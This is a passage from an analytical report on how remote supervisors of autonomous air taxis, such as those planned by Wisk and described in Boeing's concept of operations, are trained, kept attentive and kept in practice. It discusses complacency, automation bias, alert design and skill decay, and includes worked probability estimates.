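| Failure at the control station | Carry on without a flight, navigation, weather or traffic display | Yes |

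No known published company plan covers these skills one by one. Wisk's scenario exercises may well include most of them, but Aviation Week names only real-time decision-making. Wisk's interface tests included several instructions from controllers but were not meant as training.

Accepting a flight plan may be the hardest of these tasks to teach, although it looks the easiest. The fleet manager prepares the plan and a maintenance team validates the mission before the supervisor receives it, according to a poster by Wisk (2024). Most plans will therefore be good, so trainees would need to practice on plans with faults, such as a battery reserve too small for the forecast wind, and explain why they accept or refuse each one.

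Supervisors need a different kind of practice for lost link, because they cannot command the aircraft. They need to know where it will go and tell the right people. Martos and Duerksen include using a telephone to reach controllers. A good exercise would also involve removing some of the trainee's displays, since a fault in the control centre can look much like one in the aircraft.

A course cannot rehearse every combination of events. Boeing names six contingencies: loss of the link, loss of the detect and avoid system, loss of GPS, propulsion trouble, battery trouble, and a medical emergency on board. If two aircraft each have one of these, there are 21 possible combinations. With three aircraft there are 56, before counting differences in weather, traffic and phase of flight. So a supervisor needs a general method for deciding which aircraft to deal with first, and the final check should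 include combinations that the trainee has not seen.

Martos and Duerksen think a person should look at the landing area on every flight and authorise the landing at about 50 feet, because databases and sensors can miss a hazard. Boeing's plan does not clearly give the supervisor this duty. The person could be the remote pilot, watching through a camera, or an observer on the ground. If the FAA gave this job to supervisors, they would have to learn to judge a landing pad from video within a few seconds. A supervisor responsible for three aircraft could also have to approve two landings at almost the same time.

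### The case for a new qualification

Wisk presents the supervisor as the latest step in a long change in flight crews, in which computers have taken over the work of airliners' navigators and flight engineers. The company calls its supervisor "an entirely new role in aviation", open to "a wider pool of candidates". Tom Gunnarson, who leads its regulatory affairs, told Aviation Week that he wants people to concentrate on "the higher-level functions" and leave the rest to the system. On this view, a pilot's course spends many hours on skills a supervisor would never use.

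Martos and Duerksen make a similar argument about highly automated aircraft in general. Today's licences depend on how an aircraft stays up, so aeroplanes and helicopters have separate ones. That made sense when each kind had its own mechanical controls, but a computer can now make very different aircraft respond in the same way. The FAA currently adds a type rating to an ordinary licence, which they think "defeats the purpose of the automation" because the pilot has to learn more. They propose a new licence category based on how the person controls the aircraft, with classes for different levels of automation, rather like a driving licence valid only for automatic cars.

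They also describe a deadlock in which manufacturers won't build an aircraft that nobody can get a licence to fly, and regulators have little reason to create a licence for an aircraft that does not exist. This is partly why EZ-Fly, a simple control system that grew out of NASA research, has not gone into production for larger aircraft. They therefore want the FAA to develop the rules for aircraft and pilots together. Flying reports that the certification of Gen 6 involves specific requirements for the ground station and the supervisors, so it would be a natural occasion to develop both sets of rules together.

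There is also a commercial argument. Martos and Duerksen believe that a successful air taxi industry would need more pilots than exist today, largely because commercial pilot training is so expensive. This argument is weaker for Wisk than for its piloted rivals. AIN reports that Wisk considers the 1:3 ratio essential to an affordable service. At that ratio, Wisk would need far fewer supervisors than a piloted fleet of the same size would need pilots.

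### The case for starting from licensed pilots

Reliable argues on practical grounds that experienced pilots already have much of the knowledge the job requires and that training programmes for them exist. Martos and Duerksen also support this side, at least as a starting point. They recommend a single certificate for remote pilots that combines the requirements for a private pilot's licence and an instrument rating, removes some items and adds the remote skills. This is less demanding than the commercial licence and 1,200 hours described above.

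Martos and Duerksen base their model on the US Air Force, whose remote pilots first learn to fly a light aircraft, then train on instruments in a simulator, and only then study remote operations and the particular aircraft they will command. They conclude that simulators and remote flying alone are "not sufficient to provide a new pilot with the required flight experience", so they would have every trainee fly a real aircraft from the cockpit. This requirement would conflict with Wisk's wish to admit people whom the medical rules exclude, because a student normally needs a medical certificate to fly solo.

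The Air Force example is an imperfect comparison for Wisk and Reliable, whose supervisors have no control stick. Martos and Duerksen note that military drones still use conventional aeroplane controls and instruments, so a military remote pilot uses ordinary flying skills every day. Judgement about weather, traffic and what other pilots are likely to do might still carry over from the cockpit. Craig Milliard needed this judgement at Yolo County, and Martos and Duerksen include it in their list of skills. Wisk's supervisors would need it less often on their fixed routes, so a pilot's licence may be a more sensible requirement for cargo flights to small airports than for Wisk's planned service.

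### An experiment with pilots and non-pilots

Martos and Duerksen also compared the two groups in a simulated control station. Three licensed pilots used displays and an autopilot like those in a modern light aircraft, with controls modelled on those of a fighter that can land vertically. Three people who had only flown as airline passengers used EZ-Fly, in which the operator sets the flight path and the computer works out how to follow it. Both groups flew the same route with the same failures. The non-pilots flew more precisely and handled the emergencies more successfully.

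This is encouraging for Wisk, but the experiment mainly compared two machines. When a failure occurred, EZ-Fly chose a prepared route and landed the aircraft by itself, and the researchers had checked beforehand that nothing the operator did would affect the outcome. The pilots had to respond to failures themselves. After the battery cooling failed, for instance, they had four or five minutes to land. The researchers didn't test the pilots on EZ-Fly or the non-pilots on the other system, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of automation. Each group also had only three people. Even if all three non-pilots had beaten all three pilots, chance alone would produce that order one time in 20.

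Two smaller findings bear on what a licence should require. All three pilots got the aircraft's weight and balance wrong when they had to calculate it without automation, although the present licence tests this skill. In Boeing's plan, the ground crew checks the loading, so a supervisor might not need the skill. Experience in one kind of aircraft can also give a supervisor wrong expectations of another. In an earlier trial run, a pilot accustomed to fixed-wing aircraft found it hard to adapt to how poorly the simulated air taxi glided after a complete engine failure.

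The FAA and the researchers left the question of one pilot supervising many aircraft for a later project, so their proposals do not show what Wisk's supervisors would need for that part of the job. A more useful experiment would have licensed pilots and trained non-pilots handle the same emergencies with the same three aircraft at the same control station. Publishing the results of Wisk's interface tests with both groups would be a useful first step.

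## Complacency: what the plans do about it and what they leave out

Supervisors trained to handle a problem still have to notice it in time. Reliable automation makes this harder because months of uneventful flights give people good reason to stop checking it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this complacency. Wisk mainly addresses it by designing an aircraft that does not need a quick human response. This works well for sudden mechanical failures, but Boeing's plan still relies on the supervisor to notice some things.

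### What complacency is and is not

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

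In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while automation checked for engine faults. The automation sometimes missed faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer than those whose automation varied in reliability. People who only had to monitor did much better.

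So a supervisor with three quiet flights is more at risk of boredom than of complacency in this strict sense. Complacency becomes more likely when one aircraft needs attention, because the supervisor then leaves the other two to automation that has never failed. The table shows how complacency differs from four other states that can look similar to an observer.

| State | At the supervisor's desk |
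|---|---|
| Complacency | While arranging a new route for one aircraft, the supervisor ignores the battery forecasts of the other two for ten minutes, because the alert has always come in time. |
| Overload | All three aircraft need new routes at once. The supervisor wants to check the batteries but has no time. |
| Fatigue | Near the end of a night shift, the supervisor looks at a low battery forecast and does not take it in. |
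| Boredom | Nothing has happened for 40 minutes, and the supervisor is thinking about dinner. |
| Justified trust | The supervisor never checks how the computer balances the motors, because nobody on the ground could do it better or fast enough. |

The line between complacency and justified trust is the hardest to draw. One rough way is to compare the benefit of a look with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that something has gone wrong without an alert since the last look, *d* the chance that looking would reveal it in time, *L* the harm this would prevent, and *c* the cost of looking, which is mostly attention taken from other aircraft. A look is worthwhile when

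*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

For the motor corrections, *d* is nearly zero, so it makes sense never to look. For the battery forecast, *d* is high and *L* could be a forced landing, so it makes sense to look regularly even if *p* is small. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because a supervisor who looks every two minutes, as often as makes sense, can still miss a fault that develops in one minute.

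The review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on a computer's advice instead of judging for themselves. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the computer gave no warning. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A supervisor would be most exposed to it when approving a revised mission intent. If the last 500 plans were sound, the supervisor may only glance at the next one, even if it sends the aircraft to a pad that has just closed.

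### The argument for taking away the controls

Wisk's Jonathan Lovegren gave the company's reasoning in his interview with Aviation Week. With its implied conclusion added, it runs as follows:

1. People are bad at passing suddenly from relaxed monitoring to intense work.
2. The aircraft should therefore handle urgent failures itself, without waiting for anyone.
3. The supervisor has no controls to fly with, so nobody can take over late and make things worse.
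4. Inattention on the ground therefore cannot cause an accident.

Lovegren makes the first three points but not the fourth, which would have to be true for complacency to be harmless. He says that Wisk does not expect the supervisor to step in during an emergency, and that relying on the supervisor to do so would add risk.

The first step is well founded. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, after a quiet cruise over the Atlantic, stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. Lovegren says Wisk does not want its supervisors "suddenly being a fighter pilot".

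Lovegren also notes that pilot error contributes to a large majority of the accidents that US investigators record. This is weaker support, because accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent of them, and in more than 45 percent of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents, no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction. Researchers chose these incidents because the pilots succeeded, so the figures do not measure how often an ordinary flight needs a pilot, but they do show what kind of work the automation would have to take over.

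The second step is sound for failures that designers foresaw and sensors can detect. In Lovegren's example, a critical fault in the propulsion or flight systems makes the aircraft land automatically. The step is less convincing for a fault that produces no signal, or for a faulty sensor that makes a healthy aircraft land on a golf course. A supervisor could cancel that landing, but only after noticing that it was unnecessary.

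The third step, taking away the controls, prevents supervisors from making handling errors such as stalling the aircraft or overcorrecting in a gust. But they can still send the wrong command or fail to send a needed one. Whether inattention can cause an accident therefore depends on how many tasks still need a person to act in time.

### Tasks that still need someone to act in time

Boeing's ConOps leaves supervisors several such tasks. They must follow controllers' instructions, decide what happens when an aircraft does not get clearance to land, and check before and during each flight that the planned path avoids traffic, bad weather and other hazards. Boeing expects its air taxis to cruise at 110 to 120 knots. At 120 knots, if a supervisor takes a minute to act on a controller's instruction to turn, the aircraft flies two nautical miles on its old heading.

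Wisk could reasonably reply that most of these tasks come with a call or an alert, which a supervisor can still answer even if their mind has wandered. That covers most of the daily work, but not everything in the table. Boeing does not specify every prompt, so some of those listed are inferences from its plan.

| Task | Likely prompt | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Following a controller's instruction | Radio call, repeated if nobody answers | A call that the supervisor applies to the wrong aircraft |
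| Dealing with a blocked landing site | Message from the vertiport manager, who may have cameras and sensors on the pad | An obstacle that the sensors miss |
| Avoiding worsening weather | Alert if wind puts the aircraft well off schedule, or a warning from a data service | A storm building beside the route while the aircraft is on time |
| Carrying out an order to land early | Call from a controller or the fleet manager | An aircraft left off the supervisor's list when several must land |
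| Reporting a lost link | Warning at the supervisor's station | A frozen display that looks like a normal flight |
| Overriding the automation | Notice that an onboard procedure has started | That the automation has made a bad choice |

The override is the clearest case of a task without a useful prompt. Boeing lets supervisors override the automation because it may choose badly, but if the automation could detect that its choice was bad, it would presumably have made another. For example, a supervisor may be notified that the aircraft is diverting to a certain pad, but has to work out without a prompt that smoke from a nearby fire is drifting across it.

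Slow changes are another gap. Two aircraft might be heading for the same alternative pad while a headwind gradually uses up their reserves. Neither has crossed the alert threshold, but together they will soon have a problem. A supervisor who keeps an overall picture of the flights could see this early. Cargo flights to small airports leave even more for the supervisor to notice, such as the conflict Craig Milliard spotted at Yolo County.

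Boeing's plan for quieter radio could also remove an unintended safeguard. Pilots now check in by voice when they pass from one controller to the next, which shows that they are awake and listening. In 2009, controllers became concerned when the crew of a Northwest Airlines flight stopped answering. The pilots had been absorbed in their laptops and flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis. Boeing wants to automate much of the checking in and suggests synthetic or recorded voices for some calls, which would show a controller that the radio worked but not whether anyone was paying attention.

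### Whether safety depends on the supervisor noticing

Wisk could accept that supervisors will miss some of these things and argue that the aircraft is safe enough anyway. On this view, the override is an extra layer of protection, and its occasional failure does not matter much.

Suppose the automation makes a dangerous choice on 10 flights in every million. If supervisors catch 90 percent of these choices, one gets through. If complacency lowers that share to 50 percent, five get through, even though the aircraft has not changed. A company that assumes supervisors catch none does not have this problem, but its automation must then meet the safety target alone.

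Boeing does not make clear whether it assumes that safety depends on the supervisor. It expects the aircraft to complete a flight safely without a link, which suggests that safety does not depend on the supervisor. But it also makes the supervisor responsible for checking the path during flight, and it would have little reason to assign that duty if nothing depended on it. Although the aircraft is designed to need little watching, supervisors also have a legal reason to keep watching it, because they answer for the flight.

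In the safety assessment used to certify a conventional aircraft, analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked standards committees to deal better with human behaviour in these assessments, because crews do not always respond as designers expect. According to Neogi and colleagues, the industry still has no agreed way to test such assumptions, and new divisions of work between people and machines will need new studies because there is no long history to draw on. If Wisk claims that supervisors catch 90 percent of bad choices, the FAA should ask for evidence from supervisors who have done the job for months.

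### Alerts, priorities and eye trackers

The most important measure in the ConOps is automatic conformance monitoring. Software compares when an aircraft passes each point on its route with the planned time. If the difference is large enough to affect traffic flow, the software can alert the supervisor that the flight may need a new plan. Boeing prefers software for this because it considers people bad at simple monitoring.

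Neogi and colleagues are more careful about the same point. They say the Fitts report, a well-known report on dividing work between people and machines, found people to be poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. If people cannot monitor, a company should give the job to software, but if they monitor badly only when they have nothing to do but watch, it could also give them a more active part in the job.

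Conformance alerts are still a sensible measure, because they don't rely on a bored supervisor to notice a deviation. But they detect only departures from the plan, so an aircraft that follows a bad plan exactly won't set one off. Boeing's supervisor station also monitors battery reserves, winds and the aircraft's condition, so it can detect other kinds of problems. All these checks depend on correct data, and supervisors may come to trust the alerts as completely as they trust the aircraft.

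The threshold for an alert is also difficult to set. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a deviation that matters, and the software catches 99 percent of these but also gives a false alert on 1 percent of normal flights. In 100,000 flights, supervisors would receive 99 real alerts and 999 false ones. Only 9 percent of the alerts would be real, and people tend to respond more slowly when most alerts are false. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the software would miss more real deviations.

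Wisk ranks alerts based on its workload tests. This mainly addresses overload, because the ranking helps when a supervisor has several alerts at once but not when there are none. Wisk also wants to automate routine tasks, which saves time but may remove one of the few times when the supervisor looks closely at a healthy flight.

*A Remote Vehicle Operations Center's Role In Collecting Human Factors Data*, by Buck, Chancey and colleagues, reports two display faults found in NASA's 2021 simulation with its MPATH software. Warnings in the control room needed to explain how to fix a problem instead of only reporting it, and operators had to divide their attention between the main control display and a separate traffic display. The researchers recommended combining the two displays because divided attention can lead to change blindness, in which people fail to see a change in plain view. A supervisor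 with three aircraft could have the same trouble with a single crowded screen.

Wisk has not announced any plan to move eye tracking from its simulator to a working control centre, where it could warn a supervisor who was neglecting one of the aircraft. One difficulty is covering every screen. The tracker in NASA's control room records the operator's gaze 60 times a second, but only on the main control display, so when an operator looks away, the data do not show whether they are reading the traffic screen or looking at the door. Even full coverage would not show whether operators had taken in what they looked at. Supervisors might also object to constant surveillance, or learn to avoid warnings by glancing quickly at each aircraft's display.

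Boeing's other measure is to give a supervisor fewer aircraft when controllers are issuing many instructions. This is meant to prevent overload, but it should also reduce complacency, because the supervisor has fewer tasks to divide attention between. In quiet periods, though, the supervisor goes back to supervising three aircraft with very little to do.

### Why short tests cannot settle the matter

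Wisk's Erick Corona said the company's 2026 simulation with NASA took place in a "high-workload environment". This was a reasonable choice for testing overload, and it also created one of the conditions for complacency, because the supervisors had competing tasks. But the simulation could not give them long experience with automation that hardly ever fails, which is the other condition.

The participants had only four days to develop habits, and they knew they were in a test, where people expect trouble and look for it. A working supervisor might oversee 30 short flights a shift for 200 shifts a year, or 6,000 flights. If the automation fails without an alert once in 10,000 flights, that supervisor will meet an average of 0.6 such failures a year. About 55 percent of supervisors (e^(−0.6)) would meet none in a given year, and so would see no reason to check.

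Workload scores do not reveal much about complacency either. A supervisor who has stopped checking two of the three aircraft may honestly report a comfortable workload because there is less to do. A lower score could mean that Wisk has improved the screen or that supervisors have come to rely on it too much. Response times measure how quickly supervisors answer a call, but not whether they notice something that nobody has called about. Of the measures in the simulation, situation awareness comes closest to detecting complacency, especially if the questions covered the aircraft that seemed to need no attention.

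The usability tests in NASA's control room gave habits even less time to form. Their 108 runs, including training, totaled 15 hours of simulated flight, or about eight minutes each.

A better test would follow the same supervisors through six months or more of mostly uneventful work. Researchers would occasionally let the automation make a mistake without an alert, then compare how many mistakes the supervisors caught in the first week and in the last. Wisk and NASA could arrange this, at least in a simulator. According to AIN (2026), they have a five-year research agreement, and the 2026 simulation built on joint work announced in May 2025. The Texas trial, which Wisk expects to last several years, is another opportunity because its later flights should be closer to the routine of a real control centre than any simulation so far. Deliberate mistakes would be harder to justify with real aircraft,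 but Wisk could still record how often supervisors look at each flight and whether this declines.

### What the 2023 ConOps says about attention

The Boeing ConOps does not use the words "complacency", "vigilance", "boredom" or "fatigue". It uses "trust" only when discussing the public's trust in air taxis and cybersecurity, and never discusses how far a supervisor should trust the automation. It mentions handing over aircraft at shift changes but gives no shift length.

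Boeing says more about supervisors having too much to do than too little. It wants to keep their workload and demands on "cognitive bandwidth" low, avoid task saturation, and relieve a supervisor whose aircraft needs "focused attention". It treats lapses in attention mainly as a result of overload, and only its remark about simple monitoring addresses the possibility that attention also fades when the work is easy.

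The missing words do not prove that Boeing overlooked complacency. Conformance alerts address it without naming it, and Boeing promises to adopt only what human factors studies show to be safe. A concept of operations is also a broad document, and readers would expect to find the details in training manuals and certification papers. But complacency affects whether 1:3 supervision is safe at all, so Boeing should at least have included it among the assumptions. Boeing may have addressed it since. SkyGrid (2026) lists two newer documents, a concept of operations for Automated Flight Rules from December 2025 and a white paper from February 2026, but describes them as being about airspace and traffic management.

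This finding does not extend to Reliable Robotics, Xwing or Joby. Most public accounts of their supervisors come from announcements, interviews and reporters' visits, and such accounts would seldom mention complacency even if the companies trained supervisors to resist it. The companies' operations suggest somewhat different risks. Reliable describes one remote pilot per flight. That pilot has fewer competing tasks than Wisk's supervisor but may have long quiet stretches on a cargo route. Joby's 14-hour flight was far longer than one person could watch attentively without relief. Joby's supervisors also know that a safety pilot on board is watching, which may make them less attentive.

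### Measures that could be added

A warning in the training course would probably not be enough, since simple practice does not overcome complacency and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Inserted test events, duty limits and logged checks, all drawn from other kinds of work, look more promising. No known trial from 2025 or 2026 has tested any of them with air taxi supervisors, so the support for them comes from older research and experience in other fields.

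**Inserted test events.** Airport security software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners looking and records how many of the images they find. A control centre could similarly send a supervisor an occasional flight plan with a deliberate fault, such as too small a battery reserve, and see whether they reject it. This would be safest before departure, when a mistake cannot affect an aircraft in the air. The software would have to block the faulty plan from reaching the aircraft if the supervisor approved it.

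The 1993 experiment suggests this could work, because people checked better when the automation's reliability varied. It would also measure how often supervisors catch faults. If 20 supervisors each had one test a week for 50 weeks and caught 90 percent of the faults, the company would know the centre's true rate to within about two percentage points. For any one supervisor the margin would be about eight points, which is too wide to compare colleagues.

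These tests would waste some time and could confuse supervisors. With 50 tests a year and fewer than one real silent failure, supervisors would soon learn that nearly every oddity is a test. That is harmless if they respond to every oddity in the same way, but dangerous if they start to treat real faults as exercises. Tests during flight would also draw attention away from real aircraft, so the software should remove them as soon as anything real happens.

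**Duty limits.** US rules limit tower air traffic controllers to ten consecutive hours of duty, except in an emergency. A similar limit for supervisors would reduce fatigue, but boredom sets in much sooner. In laboratory studies since the 1940s, people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. Regular breaks from the screen would therefore help more than a shorter shift alone.

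Giving supervisors regular breaks requires more staff. If they spend 15 minutes of every hour away from the screens, a centre with ten desks and 30 aircraft needs 14 people on duty instead of ten. That is about 2.1 aircraft for each supervisor on duty, although the ratio at each desk is still 1:3. Each desk would also change hands every 45 minutes, and the extra handoffs bring their own risks. Since most of Boeing's flights would last no more than half an hour, the centre could schedule many of the handoffs between flights. Breaks address only part of the problem, because rested supervisors can still be complacent.

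**Logged checks.** Supervisors could regularly record something about each aircraft that they can know only by looking, such as its expected battery reserve on arrival or the nearest open landing site. This would turn passive watching into a small active task, in line with the distinction Neogi and colleagues draw. They also describe how Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State used a computer model of drone deliveries to study how the timing of checks affects monitoring. Such models could help a company decide when a check is most useful, but the company would still need tests with people to find out whether supervisors keep doing the checks properly.

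A plain button would be a poor check. Many locomotives have a device that stops the train unless the driver responds regularly, and drivers can learn to respond almost without thinking. Questions that change from one check to the next would be harder to answer by habit. The record would also let the company see whether answers come later or become less accurate over the months.

The checks take time that a company would rather have the supervisor spend on more aircraft. If a supervisor checks each aircraft every five minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, three aircraft require 12 minutes of checking an hour. The supervisor would have time for this in quiet conditions, and it might even relieve the boredom. With ten aircraft, the same routine would take 40 minutes of every hour, leaving 20 for controllers, new plans and emergencies.

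## Keeping skills that are seldom used

Logged checks and test events can keep supervisors looking at their aircraft, but a supervisor who spots a problem at once may still have forgotten how to deal with it. This is skill decay, the loss of the ability to do a task that a person has learned but seldom practises. For example, a complacent supervisor may miss a lost-link warning for two minutes, while one whose skills have decayed may see it immediately but be unable to remember where the aircraft will go next, or how to reach the controllers without the aircraft's radio.

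Inattention and loss of skill also need different remedies. Inserting a faulty flight plan among good ones tests a supervisor's attention, but it gives no practice in coordinating the response to a lost link.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of the problem. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge considers a designer who automates as many tasks as possible and leaves the rest to a human operator. When the computer fails, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. But the computer has been doing the routine work that would have maintained that skill. She writes that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".

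Bainbridge argues that without practice, people lose the finer points of manual skill, such as how far to move a control and when. They also recall knowledge best if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing the result. She expects people to understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises.

She adds that even a practiced operator needs time to build a mental picture of what a process is doing and what it will do next. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Boeing expects most flights to last half an hour or less, so a supervisor who took that long would finish at about the time the aircraft landed. An air taxi on a fixed route is much simpler than a chemical plant, but a supervisor who takes over an aircraft during an emergency may have only seconds.

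Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If so, better automation may reduce the cost of supervision less than companies hope.

She bases her argument on other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, argues in his 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation*, that the problems she described remain unsolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. The result supports her view that doing a task helps people understand it, but it does not show how fast a supervisor's skills would fade over months or years.

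### What a supervisor who never flies can forget

Wisk's supervisors have no control stick, so they have no manual flying skill to lose, which is an advantage of the design. An airline pilot who has not flown by hand for a year may handle the aircraft roughly when the autopilot disconnects. This cannot happen to a supervisor who only sends commands.

The reply does not work for knowledge and judgement. Wisk says its automation frees people for "the more complex, low-frequency tasks", which Bainbridge expected people to do badly without practice. The table sorts a supervisor's main tasks by how often they would come up in normal work. Boeing describes most of the exceptions as rare but gives no figures, so the order is partly inferred from its plan.

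| Task | Practice in normal work | What supervisors would seldom practise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a flight plan | Every flight | Refusing a bad plan, since nearly all are good |
| Speaking to controllers | Often at first, less as automation takes over | Answering two controllers at once |
| Turning an aircraft when a controller asks | Rare | Judging what the turn does to the battery reserve |
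| Choosing a diversion | Rare | Comparing landing sites when the best one is full |
| Overriding a wrong plan or automatic procedure | Very rare | Finding a better option than the automation did |
| Coordinating a lost link | Very rare | Predicting the aircraft's path and reaching controllers another way |
| Dividing attention between two emergencies | Almost never | Deciding which aircraft can wait |

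Frequently approving a computer's plans does not give a supervisor much practice in making them. Bainbridge warns that people who follow a computer's advice get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". In Boeing's plan, the fleet manager's system usually prepares a new route and the supervisor approves it. A supervisor could approve 1,000 routes, and become very quick at it, without ever having worked one out.

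One of Bainbridge's remedies is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Strauch writes that a lack of such practice contributed to an aviation accident. Wisk's supervisors cannot fly by hand, but they could practise making decisions. Once a shift, for instance, a supervisor could choose an emergency landing site for a healthy flight before seeing the software's choice, and then compare the two. This would take a minute or two and give the feedback that Bainbridge considers essential. It would be safe because the aircraft would not act on the supervisor's choice. No developer seems to have proposed such an exercise.

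Supervisors may eventually lose even the radio work. Boeing expects outside companies to supply automated traffic services, which would at first only assist operators in a "shadow-mode". After 2032, these services would take over keeping air taxis apart, and automation would handle or remove the routine radio checks. Supervisors would then get less practice than in the early years, although they might still have to speak to a controller when the automated service failed.

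### How often the hard cases would come

Suppose a supervisor oversees three aircraft that each make two flights an hour, and works 200 eight-hour shifts a year. That makes 3 × 2 × 8 × 200 = 9,600 supervised flights a year. This estimate is generous because it leaves no time for breaks or charging the aircraft between flights.

An event that occurs once in 1,000 flights, perhaps a diversion, would then happen about ten times a year. One that occurs once in 100,000 flights, perhaps a lost link combined with a motor fault, would happen about once in ten years. Roughly 62 percent of supervisors (e^(−0.48)) would not encounter the rarer event in their first five years.

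The table repeats the calculation for one and ten aircraft. The last column shows how often common events on two different aircraft would overlap if each event lasted ten minutes and the events were unrelated. With N aircraft that each have λ events per hour, and events that last D hours, overlaps occur at a rate of N(N − 1)λ²D per hour.

| Aircraft | Flights a year | Event once in 1,000 flights | Event once in 100,000 flights | Two common events at once |
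|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 3 times a year | Once in 31 years | Never |
| 3 | 9,600 | 10 times a year | Once in 10 years | Once in about 160 years |
| 10 | 32,000 | 32 times a year | Once in 3 years | Once in about 10 years |

If each supervisor oversaw three aircraft, about four in five would never face two unrelated emergencies at once in a 35-year career. Storms and network failures would make overlapping emergencies more common, but supervisors would still have to learn to handle them mainly in a simulator.

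Better automation gives supervisors less practice. If new software made the common event ten times rarer, the supervisor with three aircraft would handle it about once a year instead of ten times. Flying could still become safer. In a million flights, the number of events would fall from 1,000 to 100. If lack of practice raised the share that supervisors mishandled from 2 percent to 10 percent, mishandled events would still fall from 20 to 10. Supervisors who had stayed in practice would have mishandled only two. Skill decay would therefore reduce the safety gain, and would cancel it if the share of mishandled events reached 20 percent.

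Supervising more aircraft at once restores some of the lost practice. A supervisor with ten aircraft encounters each kind of event more than three times as often as one with three, but has nine other aircraft to think about when it happens. In Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach*, Jonathan Lovegren says supervisors will be "doing very little" in normal flight, and calls this "very necessary" when one person has five or ten aircraft. One person can therefore supervise many aircraft only if each flight requires little work, so each flight also provides little practice.

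Supervisors could also learn from one another's emergencies. In a company with 100 supervisors like the one in the example, the once-in-100,000 event would happen about ten times a year, but each supervisor would face it only about once in ten years. If the company rebuilt each case in a simulator and had everyone work through it, each supervisor would practise it about ten times a year.

How often supervisors need each skill is not public, and the developers may not know yet. According to Military and Aerospace Electronics, a team in NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations uses simulations to work out when people must intervene. The work is meant to help operators assess safety before they apply to the FAA, but the results would also show which skills need the most practice outside normal work.

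### What the developers say about practice

Boeing's 2023 ConOps does not mention recurrent training (training repeated at set intervals), simulator practice or currency for supervisors. Currency is the aviation term for having done a task recently enough to be allowed to do it again. The ConOps also has no plan to rotate supervisors between jobs to keep their skills broad. Boeing does want software that tracks training requirements, but describes it as a tool for maintenance, ground and fleet management staff. Fleet managers work in the same centre as the supervisors, so an operator could easily extend the software to cover supervisors too.

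Wisk calls its ground team "well-trained" and has probably thought about practice more than its public articles suggest. Its advertisement for a training manager lists duties that include maintaining the training programme, running sessions and assessments, and keeping records. These duties are ongoing, so Wisk seems to expect some training after the initial course. The advertisement does not specify how often supervisors would return for training or whether they would rehearse rare events.

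Wisk also has a suitable simulator, but its 2025 article on workload describes using it to improve the design rather than to train supervisors. None of the measures Ryan lists for the 2026 simulation with NASA shows how much people remember after a long gap. Wisk could find out by retesting the same supervisors on the same emergencies after six or twelve months without practice.

In its 2021 announcement, Reliable Robotics said remote pilots would no longer be limited to one or two flights a day. More flights would give them more practice in routine work and somewhat more in rare events. The announcement does not cover recurrent training or currency, but press releases seldom do, so we can infer little about the company's plans from the omission.

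Joby's plans for its ground supervisors are equally unclear. Aviation Week reports that Joby will train the pilots of its crewed air taxi in Level 7 simulators, the type that airlines use for large aircraft. Joby could reasonably give its ground supervisors a simulator of their own control station, but no such plan is publicly known.

### Whether the air carrier rules would fill the gap

These omissions would matter less if the law required the training anyway. Part 135 and Part 121, the two sets of rules that operators could use under Boeing's plan, generally require an FAA-approved training programme. Under Part 135, crew members must repeat their training every 12 months, and a captain who flies on instruments must also pass a check every six months. Similar rules for supervisors would solve much of the problem.

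The existing rules on regular checks may not cover ground supervisors, because the FAA defines a crew member as someone with duties "in an aircraft during flight time". The FAA could extend the requirement to them through an exemption, a waiver or a new rule. The agency is unlikely to let someone take legal responsibility for passengers without regular checks, but it has probably not decided what those checks would contain, since the supervisor's role is still unsettled.

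Copying pilots' rules could also produce the wrong checks. A pilot generally needs to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. The supervisor in the example would authorise 48 take-offs in a single shift, and so would always meet a similar rule, even after years without dealing with a lost link. A recent-experience rule for supervisors should instead count tasks that don't come up in normal work, and allow supervisors to do them in a simulator.

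Practicing these skills need not take much time. Boeing's six kinds of contingency can occur singly or in 21 pairs on two aircraft, which makes 27 exercises. At 15 minutes each, a supervisor could do them all in less than seven hours. Doing the full set four times a year would take 27 hours, or 1.7 percent of 1,600 working hours. The company would also need instructors and simulators, but the exercises would take few supervisor hours compared with regular breaks or spare staff.

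The simulator may not have to be elaborate. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that teaching fast and accurate manual reactions required a realistic one. Wisk's supervisors do not need fast manual reactions, so a copy of their workstation might be enough. It would have to run in real time, because supervisors can spot a falling battery forecast or a slow drift off schedule only by watching the values change.

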